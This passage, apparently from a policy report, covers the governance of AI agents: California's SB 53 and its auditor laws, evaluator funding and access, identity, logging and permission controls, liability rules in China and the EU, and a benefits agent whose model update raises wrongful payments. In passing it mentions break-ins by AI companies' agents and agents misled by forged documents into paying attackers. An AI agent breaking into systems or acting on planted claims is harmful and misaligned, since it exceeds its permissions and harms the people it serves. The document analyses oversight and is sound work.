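California also regulates developers of the most capable models, but relies more on disclosure. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers was not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The main duties apply to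 companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* described before the governor signed the bill. Companies that make help-desk or benefits agents will usually be far below that threshold.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), reviews the law a year after it passed. Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report defends this approach as a way to avoid both early rules that could lock in bad policy and late ones that leave the public exposed. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

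So far, California has been better at trusting than at verifying. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its AI evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The public can't yet judge how well incident reporting works. Shortly before the law took effect, Johnson (2025) explained that the Office of Emergency Services would publish its first report on critical incidents in 2027 and would not name the models. People learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the companies involved. Reports that omit model names may help lawmakers see whether a type of failure is becoming more common, but they can't help a city decide whether to keep its agent.

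#### New laws on auditors

California moved further towards verification on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The register must open by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

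Connecticut and Virginia enacted their own verification laws before California did, as WilmerHale notes. These laws mostly settle who may conduct audits, and other laws require companies to have them. Illinois, for example, passed an act in July that requires the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Another new California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits.

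The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. It argued that they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both. The alliance has a point about timing. A version of AB 1405 from before the signing, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, directed auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system. That may be possible for a chatbot. But the city had to invent most of its own test for an agent that pays grants, and two auditors using equally respectable methods could reach different verdicts. However, there are more than two years to develop standards before 2029, and auditors with paying clients have a reason to do so.

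An audit may also review a company's procedures without testing the agent itself. The California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a supplier has a procedure for testing updates without finding out whether the last update made the agent easier to deceive. A technical evaluation of the agent would answer that question, but it would not show whether the supplier will test the next update.

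#### Who evaluates, who pays, and what they see

Today's evaluators fall roughly into public institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profit groups, such as METR, and commercial testers, such as Knovel and Asenion. Taxpayers fund the institutes, METR relies mainly on donations, and the company under test usually pays the commercial testers. Public institutes have the least reason to please a developer, though a government that is promoting AI may want favorable results. Donations keep METR independent of fees, but they are too small to fund tests of every business agent. Only commercial testing can grow with the number of agents, so rules on payment and rotation matter most for commercial testers.

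Evaluators mostly have to negotiate with companies for access, which is why METR got more time and older records from Anthropic than from OpenAI after break-ins by the two companies' agents. An evaluator with a legal right of access could ask for records from the weeks that a company would prefer to leave out.

The field is also small. Since they worked on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise to places that need it, but they also mean an evaluator may be examining a future employer. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about an evaluator's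 job and its pitfalls.

### Controls on a running agent

Audits happen once a year at best, whereas technical controls apply to every action. The most basic control is to identify each agent with its own credential. A bank can then refuse payment orders from any other software, an investigator can trace an action to a particular agent, and the owner can cancel the credential without locking out a whole department.

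China published its first national standard for connecting agents on 26 June 2026. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that it sets out a common system of identity management in seven parts, which cover subjects including the overall architecture, identity codes and the use of tools. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard to help agents from different organisations work together securely. The state broadcaster also expects standard components to reduce development costs and bring products to market sooner, so this is another Chinese measure that both promotes and controls agents.

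An identity code shows which agent acted, but a hijacked agent keeps its valid code, much as a stolen car keeps its number plates. The code may also stay the same when the model changes. It is much more useful to an overseer if each log entry also records the model version, instructions and permissions in force at that moment.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers the security and identity of agents and the protocols they use to connect to other systems. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but buyers can write them into contracts, and a court may ask why a company ignored them.

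Most other oversight instruments depend on logs for evidence. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which suits sudden failures better than slow ones. If a city's agent reads a forged letter in March and pays the wrong account in June, the city will still have a record of the letter, but it may have deleted that record if the payment happens in November. Keeping logs longer increases the risk to residents' privacy, because the logs contain many names, incomes and addresses. One compromise is to keep a short record of each action and each change to the agent's memory for years, but delete the personal documents sooner.

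Of these controls, only permission limits prevent harm directly. They can also cover combinations of actions. For example, ordinary payment software can enforce a monthly limit per household, which would catch a large bill that someone had split into several small claims.

In practice, human oversight depends on the interface. Before an important step, a caseworker should see what will happen, in this case the amount, the account and whether the account is new. The agent's summary isn't enough on its own because it may repeat an attacker's false claims. The stop button should be on the same screen. These requirements are easy to inspect, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the caseworker will read the screen carefully.

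These controls depend on whoever runs the agent. A company that offers an agent as an online service can build them in for every customer, but someone who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home can give it all their passwords and turn off the logs.

### Liability when an agent causes harm

Liability law applies only after someone has suffered a loss. It requires neither a list of high-risk uses nor an application, so in principle it covers any agent with an identifiable owner. In practice, its reach depends largely on what the victim has to prove.

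#### China's fault rule

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 opinions on disputes involving AI. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinions are a judicial policy document, which creates no new law but carries considerable authority with the courts that apply existing law. Article 3 bases liability on fault unless a law provides otherwise, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take proper care. Courts are to consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what precautions its developer or provider took and could have taken, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

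Law professor Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, that the court treats AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, differently from generative AI. Physical products come under product liability because they can injure people and damage property directly. Generative AI mainly produces information, so its providers are liable only if they were at fault. Even in medicine and finance, where providers have to take more care, the victim still has to prove that they failed to do so.

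In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that the address was right, and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong. The user sued the developer in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost (Liang, *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*). The court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry, and the ruling is reasonable for chatbots because a wrong address does little harm until someone relies on it.

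Agents don't fit this division well. A payment agent isn't a physical object, but its mistakes take effect without anyone having to believe them. A Chinese court, in a ruling described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), held that generative AI isn't a product because it serves no specific purpose and nobody could practically test it against quality standards. The court added that the provider couldn't foresee or control the content, which doesn't normally pose a high risk. These reasons are weaker for an agent that has one job and can make payments. Shanghai's draft standards and the national requirements in preparation would weaken them further by giving courts something to measure an agent against. China's work on testing could therefore change its liability law.

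The opinions also help victims obtain evidence. According to Sun, if a party holds electronic data and refuses to produce it without good reason, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. After a road accident, a court can require a carmaker or operator to hand over complete records of what the automated driving system did, as National Business Daily's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) reports. A company that keeps no logs may struggle to show that it took care.

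Open-source developers get more protection than commercial providers. Courts may find that someone who offers free code modules isn't liable if they have disclosed the modules' functions and security risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This rule appears among the provisions on intellectual property, so it is unclear how far it would help OpenClaw's developers if a user's agent deleted a stranger's files. Jiang (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”* that the court's adjudication committee said companies can't take the profits without the responsibility, and that those who ignore obvious infringements may be liable even if nobody complained.

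#### The EU's product rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

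Suppose a system like Doctronic's renewed a prescription it should have refused, and the patient collapsed. In the EU, the patient could win by showing that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if its developer had followed good practice. In China, if the system were purely software, the patient would probably have to show that the developer had been careless, judged by the stricter standard for medical uses.

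The contrast is smaller for most office agents. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. They can't claim for purely financial losses, and companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive therefore doesn't help when an agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster or pays an invoice twice. The victim has to rely on contract, payment rules or national fault-based law, and may face much the same burden of proof as in China. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault claims over AI easier to prove.

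The directive is strongest on updates. A manufacturer is liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It can't defend itself by showing that the version it first sold was sound, so a sandbox's exit report on that version would be of little help.

### A model update after approval

Suppose the benefits agent enters service in January 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply, and the supplier replaces the agent's model in March. The new model writes clearer letters but more readily accepts the information it is given. The share of wrongful payments rises from 0.5% to 1%, which means one extra mistake a day if the agent handles 200 payments daily.

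The sandbox and the original test can't detect this change because they examined the old model. The AI Act might not require a new conformity assessment if the supplier foresaw model updates in its first one. The duties on model developers usually require the new model's developer to describe it to the supplier, but they don't require anyone to test it on split heating bills. The city gets a chance to object only if a contract requires notice and a repeat test, and a repeat of 100 tasks would probably miss such a small change.

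Permission limits then cap the loss from each mistake at 200 euros, regardless of the model's reasoning. A monthly limit per household would also stop most of the split claims.

Finding the problem takes monitoring. By Kaur's calculation, a reliable comparison needs about 3,700 cases for each version. If caseworkers recheck every payment, they will have that many after 19 working days, when the extra mistakes will have cost at most about 3,700 euros. If they recheck one payment in ten, they will need 185 working days, or more than eight months, and the extra mistakes will have cost up to 37,000 euros. The AI Act requires monitoring but doesn't set the share of decisions to recheck, so the city has to weigh the cost of caseworkers' time against the cost of mistakes.

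If the logs record the model version, city staff can see that the errors began with the update, suspend the agent and ask for the old model back. Otherwise, they would know only that wrongful payments had increased, and might blame a new kind of fraud.

An auditor could later ask why the supplier released the update without a suitable test, and whether other cities had the same problem. Incident reporting would probably miss the problem, since no single payment was serious. Liability would give the supplier a reason to be more careful next time, but mainly through its contract with the city, because the directive doesn't cover the city's loss.

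A sandbox could still help if its plan included a model update. The authority could ask the supplier to change the model halfway through the trial, perhaps to a deliberately worse one, and see how long the city took to notice and whether it could restore the old version. That would test the monitoring and rollback arrangements that everyone depends on after release. The supplier can use the same arrangements for later versions, whereas one model's scores soon go out of date.

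| Instrument | Who acts | When | On what evidence | With what power | Which agents escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | An authority and a firm that applied | Before or around release | A supervised trial | Advise, stop the trial, sometimes waive a rule | Any whose maker doesn't apply, and in the EU most agents already in use |
| Evaluation platform | Testers | Before release and after changes | Test runs | Report, unless a law or contract attaches consequences | Any that nobody submits, and later versions |
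| EU high-risk duties | Provider, deployer and market authorities | Before and during use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Technical documents, logs, incident reports | Fines, suspension, withdrawal from the market | Ordinary office, coding and shopping agents, and some older systems |
| EU duties on models | Model provider and AI Office | Before release and throughout the model's life | Model tests and documents | Fines and restrictions on the model | Failures that come from an agent's tools and permissions |
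| SB 53 | Large developers and the state of California | Before release and after critical incidents | Published safety plans and incident reports | Penalties for breaking the law's duties | Agents from smaller companies, and everyday failures |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Usually once a year | Internal controls and whatever access the auditor gets | Report, with consequences that depend on the law | Agents that no law requires anyone to audit, and changes between audits |
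| Identity, logs and permissions | Developer and operator | At every action | Live records | Block an action or stop the agent | Agents whose owners switch the controls off |
| Liability | Victims and courts | After harm | Logs and expert testimony | Compensation | Agents with no identifiable or solvent owner, and losses that the law doesn't cover |
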